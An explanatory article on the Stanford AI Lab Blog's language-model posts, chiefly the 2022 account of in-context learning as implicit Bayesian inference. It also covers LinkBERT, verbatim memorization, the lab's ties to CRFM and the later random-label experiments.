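# The Stanford AI Lab Blog on Foundation Models and In-Context Learning

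## The blog's posts on language models and their ties to foundation-model research

The Stanford AI Lab (SAIL) Blog is where students, faculty and researchers at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory explain their work to the general public. The lab launched the blog in 2018, when it had 18 faculty members, 16 affiliated faculty and hundreds of students, and hoped to reach readers "beyond the academic and technical community". A typical post explains one research paper with pictures and worked examples, while other posts list the papers that lab members are presenting at conferences. Much of the blog covers robotics, computer vision and medicine, and a minority of posts are about language models. The best-known post on in-context learning is *How does in-context learning work?*, which Sang Michael Xie and Sewon Min published on August 1, 2022.

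Xie and Min tried to explain how GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could pick up a task from a handful of examples, a question that had no settled answer. They combined two papers by separate groups, one presenting a mathematical theory and the other reporting experiments whose results seemed odd under ordinary ideas of learning. They proposed that a model uses the examples to infer which already learned concept applies.

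A few terms are needed before going further. A language model is a system that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It acquires this ability in pretraining, the first and general stage of training, on a very large body of text. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Here is a short one:

```
Sales rose by a third. // Positive
The plant will close in May. // Negative
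Orders doubled this quarter. //
```

A capable model continues with "Positive", even though the prompt doesn't tell it to judge whether the news is good or bad. In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt like this, without any change to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Xie and Min describe this as a puzzle because pretraining only trains the model to predict the next token and never directly trains it to learn from examples.

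Their answer relies on Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicts the evidence. The revised probability, called the posterior, is written P(hypothesis | evidence) and is proportional to P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis). Suppose the outputs in the prompt above are at first equally likely to give the sentiment of the news or its topic. If the word "Positive" has a 50% chance of following the first sentence under the sentiment reading and a 1% chance under the topic reading, seeing it raises the probability of the sentiment reading from 50% to about 98%.

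A foundation model, such as GPT-3, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in 2021, in a different part of the university from the one that produced the blog.

### The posts in order

As of February 2026, seven posts in the Stanford AI Lab Blog's tag index cover the main line of the language-model work.

| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
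| March 24, 2020 | *BERT, ELMo, & GPT-2: How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* | How far a word's internal representation depends on the text around it |
| May 28, 2021 | *Extrapolating to Unnatural Language Processing with GPT-3's In-context Learning* | Artificial tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain |
| May 31, 2022 | *LinkBERT: Improving Language Model Training with Document Link* | Pretraining on documents together with those they link to |
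| August 1, 2022 | *How does in-context learning work?* | In-context learning as Bayesian inference |
| April 28, 2025 | *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* | When and how models reproduce training text word for word |
| August 12, 2025 | *How a 20-Year-Old Algorithm Can Help Us Understand Transformer Embeddings* | Breaking internal representations into simpler parts |
| February 24, 2026 | *Theory of Space* | Whether models can form beliefs about a space by exploring it |

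The selection leaves out many posts, including one from 2021 on whether language models know how heavy an elephant is and one from 2024 on Vietnamese models. It also doesn't show how much the blog's output fell. The index lists nineteen explanatory posts from 2021 but only three from 2023, when public interest in language models took off. Between August 2022 and April 2025, the blog published nothing comparable to Xie and Min's post on how language models learn from text, which may partly explain why theirs remained the one to cite.

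Most of these posts bear on how much of a model's behavior comes from the text it is given and how much comes from pretraining. The earliest is about the effect of the given text. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec gave "mouse" the same vector whether the passage was about rodents or computers, while ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 compute a new one each time the word occurs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures how much these vectors vary.

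One measure is the average cosine similarity, or closeness in direction, between a word's vectors in all the contexts where it occurs. This figure has to be compared with the similarity between random words. In the Stanford AI Lab post's example, two occurrences of "dog" have a similarity of 0.95. If any two randomly chosen words also score 0.95, because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, the score isn't evidence that context hardly matters. Vectors in the upper layers of BERT and GPT-2 do point in similar directions, so Ethayarajh subtracted a baseline computed from randomly sampled words.

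After that correction, even the best possible fixed vector accounted on average for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. Words like "the" have few senses but appear beside many different words, and their vectors varied among the most. These results rule out the simple picture in which a model assigns each occurrence of a word one of a few dictionary senses. They do not explain how a model could learn a task from context, and none of the three models was a strong in-context learner.

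In May 2021, Frieda Rong shifted the focus from vectors to behaviour, reporting that GPT-3 could learn made-up tasks such as matching sports to animals. LinkBERT and the 2022 post then focused on pretraining. The August 2025 post returned to vectors, and its tags suggest that it covers k-SVD, a dictionary-learning method that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned set, in the hope that people can interpret the entries.

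*Theory of Space* presents a benchmark of spatial reasoning for language models and for models that also process images. The Stanford AI Lab's list of papers for the ICLR conference in April 2026 names fourteen authors for it, including Li Fei-Fei and Yejin Choi. Similar lists followed for the lab's papers at CVPR in June and ICML in July. The July list includes *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, so the lab was still working on the subject of the 2022 post four years later.

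### LinkBERT: changing what stands side by side in training

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a language model in a looser sense than the one above. It fills in words hidden in the middle of a text. Given "My __ is fetching the ball", for example, it should supply "dog". Michihiro Yasunaga, Jure Leskovec and Percy Liang noticed that BERT, like most models of the time, learned from one document at a time, although some facts are spread across two. In the example from the Stanford AI Lab post, Wikipedia's article on the Tidal Basin in Washington mentions the National Cherry Blossom Festival, and the festival's own article mentions Japanese cherry trees. A reader has to follow the link from the first article to the second to learn that the Tidal Basin has Japanese cherry trees.

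Their solution, LinkBERT, keeps the model's design but rearranges its training text. They first built a graph in which each document is a node and a directed edge runs from document *i* to document *j* if *i* links to *j*. For general text, they used Wikipedia and its hyperlinks. For biomedical text, they used PubMed, a database of medical papers, and its citations.

They then cut every document into segments of about 256 tokens, half of what BERT can take in at once, and joined the segments in pairs. The second segment of a pair could come from one of these places:

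- directly after the first segment, in the same document, much as in earlier training methods;
- a random other document;
- a document that the first one links to.

Linked pairs put the Tidal Basin and the cherry trees into one training example. The model trains on two objectives at once. The first is BERT's own masked language modeling, in which the model predicts hidden tokens from the remaining ones, which may now include text from a linked document. The second, document relation prediction, makes the model classify each pair as contiguous, random or linked, so the training data must include all three kinds. In graph-learning terms, the first objective amounts to predicting a node's hidden features from its neighbours, and the second to predicting whether an edge exists.

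LinkBERT beat BERT across general benchmarks, and its biomedical version beat PubmedBERT, which was trained without links, by a wider margin. In their 2022 paper, Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang reported gains of about five percentage points on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, whose questions often require facts from several places, and about seven points on the biomedical BioASQ questions and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

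One HotpotQA example shows the kind of error that LinkBERT avoided. The question is about the headquarters of the organization that took over a firm called Roden Brothers in 1953. BERT tended to answer "Toronto", a place name in the document about Roden Brothers, while LinkBERT used the second document to reach "Montreal". LinkBERT also stayed accurate when the researchers added irrelevant documents to the input, which lowered BERT's accuracy. It still outperformed BERT by a large margin when both models were fine-tuned on only 10% or 1% of the usual question-answering data.

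LinkBERT set records on medical benchmarks in 2022, but models of its size and type have long since fallen far behind the large general models. Its comparison with BERT is still informative because both models were trained on the same corpora, and the main difference was which pieces of text appeared together during training. In a post two months later, Xie and Min similarly traced a model's ability to the coherence of related text in pretraining, though they looked within a single document and Yasunaga and his colleagues looked across several.

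### Verbatim memorization: what pretraining leaves behind

If in-context learning draws on what a model has already learned, then how the model stores that knowledge matters. The April 2025 post examines an extreme case, text that a model can repeat word for word. The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI prompted the post. A 127-page exhibit in the suit showed GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of the newspaper's articles when given their opening sentences.

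In the usual test for memorization, researchers give a model the first *K* tokens of a passage and count the passage as memorized if the next *L* tokens the model produces match the training data. Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts, who wrote the underlying paper, found that this test can give false positives. Their example in the Stanford AI Lab post comes from Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open models whose developers published the training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Given the start of a list of medical abbreviations, the model produced the exact continuation, which occurs only once in its training data. An earlier checkpoint, saved before training had reached that passage, produced the same words. Someone who knows the abbreviations could write the same continuation, so the match doesn't show that the model memorized the passage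 after seeing it once.

So the proper question is a counterfactual one: would the model produce this text if it had never seen it? Training a second model from scratch without the passage would answer that, at great expense. Huang and her colleagues found a cheaper way:

1. Take a Pythia checkpoint and make two copies of it.
2. Continue pretraining the first copy, the control, on ordinary data.
3. Continue pretraining the second, the treatment, on nearly identical data into which a chosen passage has been inserted at a fixed frequency.
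4. Compare how much of the passage each copy can reproduce.

Because the researchers choose both the passage and how often it appears, they can vary one while holding the other fixed, which is impossible with a finished model and the data it was trained on.

A passage had to recur a fair number of times before a model could reproduce it verbatim. For a given model size, later and better checkpoints memorized more of what the researchers inserted. Passages with scrambled tokens were harder for the later checkpoints to memorize than the originals. These results suggest that memorization depends on the general ability to model language rather than on a separate store of copied strings.

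Huang and her colleagues also looked for where a model stores a memorized passage. They replaced the internal state at one point in a prompt with the state from an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model stopped reciting the passage. Their test case was the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, in which the Dursleys are perfectly normal, "thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the Dursleys' name, through features in the middle layers of the network. The word "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", so the model had produced it from ordinary knowledge of English. The model also recited the same ending when the prompt used the name Weasley, which belongs to another family in the books, or described the couple in slightly different words.

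This makes it hard to delete a passage from a finished model. The team tried three published methods of "unlearning" on 90 memorized sequences of at least 50 tokens each. The methods seemed to work with the original prompt, but when the researchers changed a word or started from a different point in the passage, they could extract 10 to 15 more tokens of it. For instance, after unlearning, a model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet from its opening lines, but it did when prompted from a few lines further on.

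The researchers' warning that good guesses can look like memories may apply to a few of the extra tokens in this last test, but guessing seems unlikely to explain much of the result when the text is a Shakespeare sonnet. A stronger limitation is that they tested only three methods, and a better one might do more. They also point to earlier stages, such as removing duplicates from the training data.

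The Weasley prompt is the most relevant detail for in-context learning. It shows that a prompt's general character can be enough to make a model recall something from pretraining, even when the prompt doesn't match the original text. Xie and Min's theory depends on models doing something similar. However, reciting a sentence is much simpler than performing a task, and Huang and her colleagues did not set out to test that theory.

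### The ties to CRFM

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) was founded in 2021 and is part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Percy Liang directs it. In August 2021, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that introduced the term "foundation model".

The center and the blog are connected mostly through people. Liang co-wrote papers behind two of the seven posts, the LinkBERT paper and the one covered in the theoretical half of the 2022 post. Xie, Yasunaga and Ethayarajh all co-wrote the 2021 report, as did Dorsa Sadigh, whom the blog lists as its faculty adviser, and Drew Hudson, whom it lists as an editor. This overlap is limited evidence of a close tie, since a report with over a hundred authors, most of them at Stanford, was bound to include much of the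 AI lab.

The written links are weaker. Yasunaga and his colleagues cite the 2021 report to support their remark that language models have become the foundation of language technology. Xie and Min thank Bommasani and Liang for comments on their draft but do not cite the report, and they use the term "large language models" throughout. The tag index lists only two posts under "foundation models", *Theory of Space* and a robotics post from December 2024.

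CRFM announces its work on its own blog rather than the SAIL Blog. It presented HELM, its broad evaluation of language models, there in 2022 and Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, in 2023. The lab and the center were thus separate bodies with many members in common when the 2022 post came out. Their formal ties became closer in 2025, when SAIL joined forces with HAI, the center's parent institute.

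The 2022 post also drew partly on research done outside Stanford. Xie, Aditi Raghunathan, Liang and Tengyu Ma, all then at Stanford, developed the theory. The experiments were by Min, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and six co-authors at Washington, Meta AI and the Allen Institute for AI. Min's group had not designed them to test Xie's theory, and Xie and Min connected the two in the post.

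## How the 2022 post explains in-context learning as Bayesian inference

Before GPT-3, researchers had used meta-learning, which explicitly trains models to learn from examples. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, yet it can also learn from examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt in which "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" come before "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Ordinary documents rarely jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, so it's unclear why training on them should help with a list like this.

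### From documents to prompts

The explanation starts from the fact that sentences in the same document tend to be related. A Wikipedia biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and an FAQ page alternates between questions and answers. Xie and Min suppose that each document comes from a "concept", a latent (unobserved) variable containing statistics about the whole document. A "news topics" concept, for example, covers which words are likely, how news articles are written and how a story relates to its topic. In reality, several variables might contain these statistics, but Xie and Min group them into one for simplicity.

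To predict such a document well, a model has to infer its concept from the earlier text, because whether a nationality or a price should come next depends on the kind of page. Pretraining therefore gives the model practice at inferring concepts, although this is not an explicit training objective. The model makes the same inference from a prompt, whose examples share one concept, the prompt concept. Here, that concept includes the relation between names and nationalities in biographies. The model already learned this relation in pretraining and only needs to infer that it is the relevant one.

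*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematical support for the step from prediction to inference. In one toy case, the training text comes from two unconnected sources, one about Harry Potter and one about Willy Wonka, so a good predictor must use the earlier tokens to identify the source. The researchers also calculated in advance how fast prediction should improve with more context on several synthetic datasets, and the transformers they trained converged to the calculated curves.

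However, they count any such improvement as in-context learning, and they restrict their proof to text that resembles the training data, which a list of unrelated examples does not. Xie and Min call this "the logical leap in the explanation", and most of their mathematics is about justifying it.

### The formula

The central formula gives the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

```
p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)
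```

The left side is the probability of an output, such as "Polish", given the prompt. On the right, p(concept | prompt) is the posterior probability of a concept, and p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability of the output if that concept were certain. The integral sums the products of these two terms over all possible concepts, so more probable concepts have more influence on the prediction.

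Suppose the posterior is 90% for biographies and 10% for some other concept, and "Polish" has a probability of 80% under the first and 1% under the second. Its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 72%. The model "learns" the task in the sense that further examples push the posterior for biographies towards 100%, so the prediction approaches the 80% that the model would give if the concept were specified from the start.

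The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. The interpretation doesn't require the model to evaluate an integral. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" inference: the heavy computation needed to find an inference rule happens once, during pretraining, and the model then reuses the rule for every prompt. The model's outputs approximate what Bayes' rule would give for the mixture of text in pretraining, so they also depend on the assumptions built into that mixture.

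### A mixture of hidden Markov models

To prove that a prompt can reveal its concept, Xie and colleagues modeled text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of hidden states, each of which depends only on the one before it. Each state produces a visible token, which depends only on that state. A transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each state to every other. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", with a high probability of moving from "name" to "nationality".

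In this formal model, a concept is a transition matrix. Generating a document means picking a concept at random and running the hidden Markov model with that matrix for the whole document. In a prompt, by contrast, each example is a separate run of *k* tokens under the prompt concept, and its last token is the output. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples.

These joins between examples can mislead the inference. After "German", a biography would normally continue with an occupation, but the prompt continues with "Mahatma Gandhi". This jump is improbable under the right concept, and if it is less improbable under a wrong one, it counts as evidence for the wrong one under Bayes' rule. Xie and Min call this noise. The signal is the evidence inside the examples, which comes from the inputs, the format, and the input-output mapping.

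To measure the signal, Xie and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart:

```
KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]
```

For each outcome x, the logarithm shows how much more probable x is under P than under Q. The formula averages this over outcomes that occur as often as P implies. The result is zero when the distributions are identical. Writing θ* for the prompt concept and θ for a rival, let KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) be the average divergence between their predictions for the *j*th token of an example. In-context learning works if, for every rival θ,

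```
KL_1(θ* ‖ θ) + ... + KL_k(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim
```

The left side is the signal in one example, and the right side is a bound on the noise. The term ε_start accounts for examples that begin in a state where documents with the right concept rarely begin. The term ε_delim accounts for delimiters that are more probable under a rival concept than under the right one.

The theorem shows that when this condition and some technical assumptions hold, the model's most probable output becomes the most probable output under the prompt concept as the number of examples *n* grows without limit. The error rate falls to the lowest that any predictor could achieve, which may be above zero because some inputs have several plausible outputs. The proof divides the probability of the whole prompt under a rival concept by its probability under the prompt concept. This ratio equals exp(*n* × *r*), where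 *r* is the average contribution of each example to the ratio's logarithm. If the signal exceeds the noise, *r* approaches a negative limit, so the ratio shrinks towards zero and the rival's contribution to the integral vanishes.

Longer examples increase the signal without adding joins. Some other concepts may still be too similar to the right one to meet the condition, but their predictions are also similar, so confusing them with it does little harm. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues proved that the remaining excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k* as examples get longer. Longer examples therefore lower the limit that the error approaches as more examples are added.

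They also tested longer examples with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples of 200 to 300 characters and 70.7% with five of 500 to 600 characters, even though the test passages were all short. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, so a longer prompt alone did not improve accuracy. Ten different short examples gave 71.4%. Accuracy rose with longer examples, as expected, but a gain of 0.9 percentage points is weak support.

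### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the odds for the right concept are 1:9, or 10%, before the first example. Each example is four times as probable under the right concept as under its rivals, so it multiplies the odds by 4, and the unnatural join then halves them. Each example therefore doubles the odds overall, and after eight examples they are 256:9, or about 97%.

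| Factor from each example | Factor after the join | Probability of the right concept after 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1% |

If weaker evidence reduces the factor from 4 to 3, the probability of the right concept is only about 74% after eight examples, but almost 99% after sixteen. Xie and Min can therefore explain why models still did well in experiments that put random outputs in their prompts. Losing one source of evidence weakens the signal but may leave it stronger than the noise. If the factor falls below 2, each further example makes the right concept less probable.

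Longer examples help here too. Suppose each example is twice as long and its second half is as informative as the first. Each example then multiplies the odds by 16, and the single join reduces this to 8. Four such examples contain as much text as eight short ones, but they bring the probability to 99.8%.

On a log scale, the factor of 4 corresponds to the signal in the theorem and the halving corresponds to the noise. The theorem is more conservative than the example because its noise terms are worst-case bounds, so a prompt that fails the theorem's condition may still work.

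### The GINC experiments

The theorem is about probability distributions, so Xie and colleagues also had to check whether neural networks behave this way. They built a synthetic dataset, GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset), with the structure the theory assumes. It has 1,000 training documents of 10,240 tokens each, about ten million in total, and every document follows one of five concepts.

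Each hidden state in GINC pairs an entity, like a particular person, with a property, like a nationality. A ten-by-ten table maps each pair to a token, which is a meaningless string of letters such as "aw". The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next while the property changes. The concepts differ only in how one property follows another.

Xie and colleagues trained Transformers based on GPT-2, and also an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. They gave the models prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. The table shows accuracy on the longest prompts, averaged over five training runs, for vocabularies of 50, 100 and 150 tokens.

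| Model | Parameters | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number and length of the examples, in line with the theory. A larger vocabulary also made the task easier, even though there were more possible answers, because each token gave more information about the hidden state that produced it.

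Some experiments removed structure from the pretraining data. When the data contained only one concept, adding examples to the prompt did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when the data had random transitions, even though the model then saw every possible pair of neighboring tokens, so variety in the training text was not enough without a mixture of concepts. The model also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts absent from pretraining, which fits the idea that a prompt selects among concepts the model has already learned.

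GINC also reproduced some oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one setting, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and it recovered only when the prompt included more. Xie and colleagues suspected that the unnatural structure of the prompt caused the initial drop, much as the joins do in the worked example. The theorem does little to explain the effect of order, since it covers only the limit of infinitely many examples.

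These experiments are good evidence that concepts running through whole documents can produce in-context learning in small networks. They can't show that ordinary text has the same effect on large networks, and Xie and Min propose this only as a hypothesis.

### Does a good predictor have to be Bayesian?

The theory assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly, which is why the formula can use the same *p* for both. Gabriel Poesia found the overall account convincing but noticed a gap in this step, according to *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a review in the online AI magazine The Gradient. A Bayesian predictor can learn in context and achieve the lowest possible error, but it doesn't follow that every model with the lowest possible error behaves like a Bayesian predictor.

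The review also includes two objections from Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge. He thought that the theory made very strong assumptions about how the task in a prompt relates to the pretraining mixture, and that the task was more like continuing a sequence than classifying something. The second objection seems right, because an output in the formal model is the next token of a sequence that follows the pretraining pattern, and "Positive" is a less natural way to continue a news sentence.

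Huszár later helped develop an argument close to Poesia's as senior author of *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024). In it, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues start from Xie's mixture of hidden Markov models. They keep almost all of its probabilities but swap the most probable and second most probable outputs after certain long prompts. The altered distribution gets those prompts wrong, yet its KL divergence from the original can be arbitrarily small, because long lists of unrelated examples are so rare in the original distribution that errors on them add very little to the divergence.

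So even an almost perfect fit to the training distribution doesn't guarantee in-context learning. The proof constructs a separate altered distribution for each prompt length and doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Since real models do learn in context, Reizinger and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others. Their result is compatible with the proof by Riechers and colleagues, which covers only text that resembles the training data.

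The GINC results show that two models can predict pretraining text about equally well and still differ in how well they learn from prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the LSTM was slightly worse than the 16-layer Transformer at predicting held-out documents, with a loss of 1.35 against 1.33, but its in-context accuracy was 11 percentage points higher.

An informal research note, *A Research Question*, describes a case in which exact Bayesian inference would be a poor strategy. Suppose a model trains on sequences of two symbols, A and B, and A makes up either one-third or two-thirds of each sequence. In the test sequence, A and B are equally likely. Each A doubles the odds of the two-thirds hypothesis, and each B halves them. If 100 symbols happen to include 55 As and 45 Bs, the odds reach 1,024:1, and exact Bayesian inference gives the next symbol about a two-thirds chance of being A,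 when the correct probability is one-half.

Pretraining does not determine whether a real model would make this mistake. In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (2025), Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues found in small-scale experiments that Transformers were less prone than Bayesian inference to settle on a single hypothesis.

The Gradient's reviewer considered the original objections "not entirely damning" and suggested that Bayesian inference might still explain some forms of extrapolation. That doesn't close Poesia's gap, but the theory is still useful for describing what a model's answers should look like when it has learned the training distribution well. It is much less useful for describing what happens inside the model. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) similarly distinguishes between answering a new query correctly, which is all the theorem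 guarantees, and recovering the concept behind the examples.

The hidden Markov assumption is probably a less serious weakness. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, prefer a model of text in which each token depends on all the earlier tokens, but they note that Wies and colleagues had relaxed the assumption in 2023. The idea of inferring a hidden task can therefore hold without hidden Markov models.

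In the Stanford AI Lab post, Xie and Min acknowledged several limits of their theory. The most important is that the theorem assumes the model has already learned the prompt concept, yet GPT-3 could learn Frieda Rong's made-up task of matching sports to animals, which was unlikely to appear in its pretraining data. They suggested that a concept might have several parts, such as syntax and meaning, which a model could combine in new ways. For example, a model might apply swapping and copying, which are useful in ordinary text, to familiar categories like sports and animals. This is plausible, but their theory did not include it, and the GINC models showed no such ability with new concepts.

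They also noted that their framework covers only the effect of pretraining data. It leaves out model size, architecture and training objective, although size and architecture both made a large difference in their GINC experiments. They could not say which parts of real pretraining text contribute most to in-context learning.

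## What the random-label experiments and later tests show

Xie and Min's main evidence from real language models is the random-label experiment. The researchers keep the inputs of the examples in a prompt but draw each output at random from the allowed set, so a glowing movie review may be labeled "negative". *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared these prompts with ordinary ones and with prompts that had no examples.

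The random-label experiments used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each in two ways, for a total of 12 models. The direct method picks the output that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the output that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones, usually with 16 examples per prompt. The two largest language models, one of them GPT-3, ran on only six of the datasets.

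Models generally did much better with correct examples than with none. Replacing the outputs in those examples with random ones lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every output was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain from examples in multiple choice, though it lost nearly 10 points in classification.

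Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the inputs with random news sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the set of outputs with random English words, such as "wave", lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but made little difference with the channel method, which never has to produce an output. Prompts that listed only inputs or only outputs did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse.

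Xie and Min took these results as support for their theory, in which a model can still identify the task when the prompt lacks one source of evidence. The model would then use the input-output mapping it learned from its pretraining data, where praise and the word "positive" often occur together. An ordinary classifier trained on random labels would learn nothing useful.

However, the results also fit other accounts. A model might use the examples only for the form of an answer and produce its content from what it learned in pretraining, which doesn't require a posterior over concepts.

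Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that random labels are harmless, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sentiment concept gives a review its correct label 95% of the time, while a rival concept assigns labels by coin flip. Each correct label multiplies the odds for sentiment by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each wrong one by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. After 16 examples, half of them wrong, the odds have fallen by a factor of almost 600,000. If the sentiment concept gives the correct label only 70% of the time, they fall by a factor of about four. The theory is consistent with either a small or a large drop in performance, depending on how rare coin-flip labels were in pretraining and how often the sentiment concept gives the correct label. Coin-flip labels are probably very rare in ordinary text, so Xie and Min's explanation is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

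### Common numbers and made-up categories

Xie and Min also drew on a study of arithmetic, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-J on addition and multiplication and counted how often each number occurs in its training text. With two examples in the prompt, accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth, though even the least common numbers occurred millions of times. The model's accuracy was over 20 points higher with 24 than with 23.

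Razeghi and colleagues saw this as a reason to doubt how far models reason beyond their training data. Xie and Min saw it as evidence for their theory, since familiarity with the terms should help a model locate the right concept. But the prompt "What is 24 times 18?" already states the task, so the model has little left to locate. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained more products of common numbers.

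Another version of the test replaced "times" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. In this version, the gap grew from 14 points with two examples to about 40 with sixteen, while overall accuracy rose from 3% to 11%. This fits Xie and Min's reading better. But the model still had to do the multiplication, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of multiplying from the difficulty of recognizing the task.

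Frieda Rong's made-up task is harder for the theory to explain, because GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. According to Xie and Min, the model almost perfectly followed the task's labels, which called sports animals, vegetables sports and so on. The mapping in the examples mattered here, because the model had no other way to discover it.

Xie and Min suggested that models may behave differently on synthetic tasks than on ordinary benchmarks. Their more substantial reply was that a model can combine parts of concepts in new ways, which is called composition. A model that had learned 100 sets of categories and 10 ways of rearranging labels could combine them to represent 1,000 tasks, most of which it had never seen.

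However, this idea makes the theory harder to test. If every rule a model learns counts as a new combination of old parts, no success on a new task can contradict the theory. To test it, researchers would need to specify the parts in advance and check whether models fail on tasks that need different ones.

### The dispute over labels

Before Xie and Min published their post, Yoo, Kim and colleagues had challenged the random-label result in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (May 2022). They objected that averages over many datasets hid large differences between the datasets. They varied the share of correct labels in prompts for 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. Accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage-point drop in correct labels. At that rate, replacing correct labels with random ones in a two-way task, which leaves about half of them correct, would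 lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct labels and entirely wrong ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Half of the 12 models Min and colleagues tested used the channel method, which is less sensitive to labels. Yoo and colleagues also found that labels mattered least on tasks where a model could barely beat guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues acknowledged that, with the direct method, several of their models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets. They also reported a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

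A model's accuracy can also stay the same while its confidence in the correct answers falls. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log of the probability that models gave to the correct label. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered this by 0.51 on a movie-review dataset. The model typically gave the right answer about 1.7 times as much probability when the labels in its prompt were correct as when they were random. The drop was larger with longer prompts and in larger models. The Bayesian arithmetic above would predict the effect of prompt length, since each further batch of random labels is more evidence against the sentiment concept.

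By 2023, researchers were also changing labels in ways that could separate what a model already knew from what it learned from the prompt. The table shows the main variants for sentiment classification.

| Labels in the prompt | Label on a favorable review | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Positive" | Prior knowledge and the mapping |
| Random | "Positive" or "Negative", by chance | Prior knowledge |
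| Abstract | "1" or "Foo", used consistently | The mapping |
| Flipped | "Negative" | The mapping, against prior knowledge |

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used the first three variants on 16 datasets in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They distinguished task recognition, in which a model identifies a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with numbers for labels as with the real words.

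The random-label result describes one of the two abilities well. Small models rely heavily on that ability, while large models have both. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

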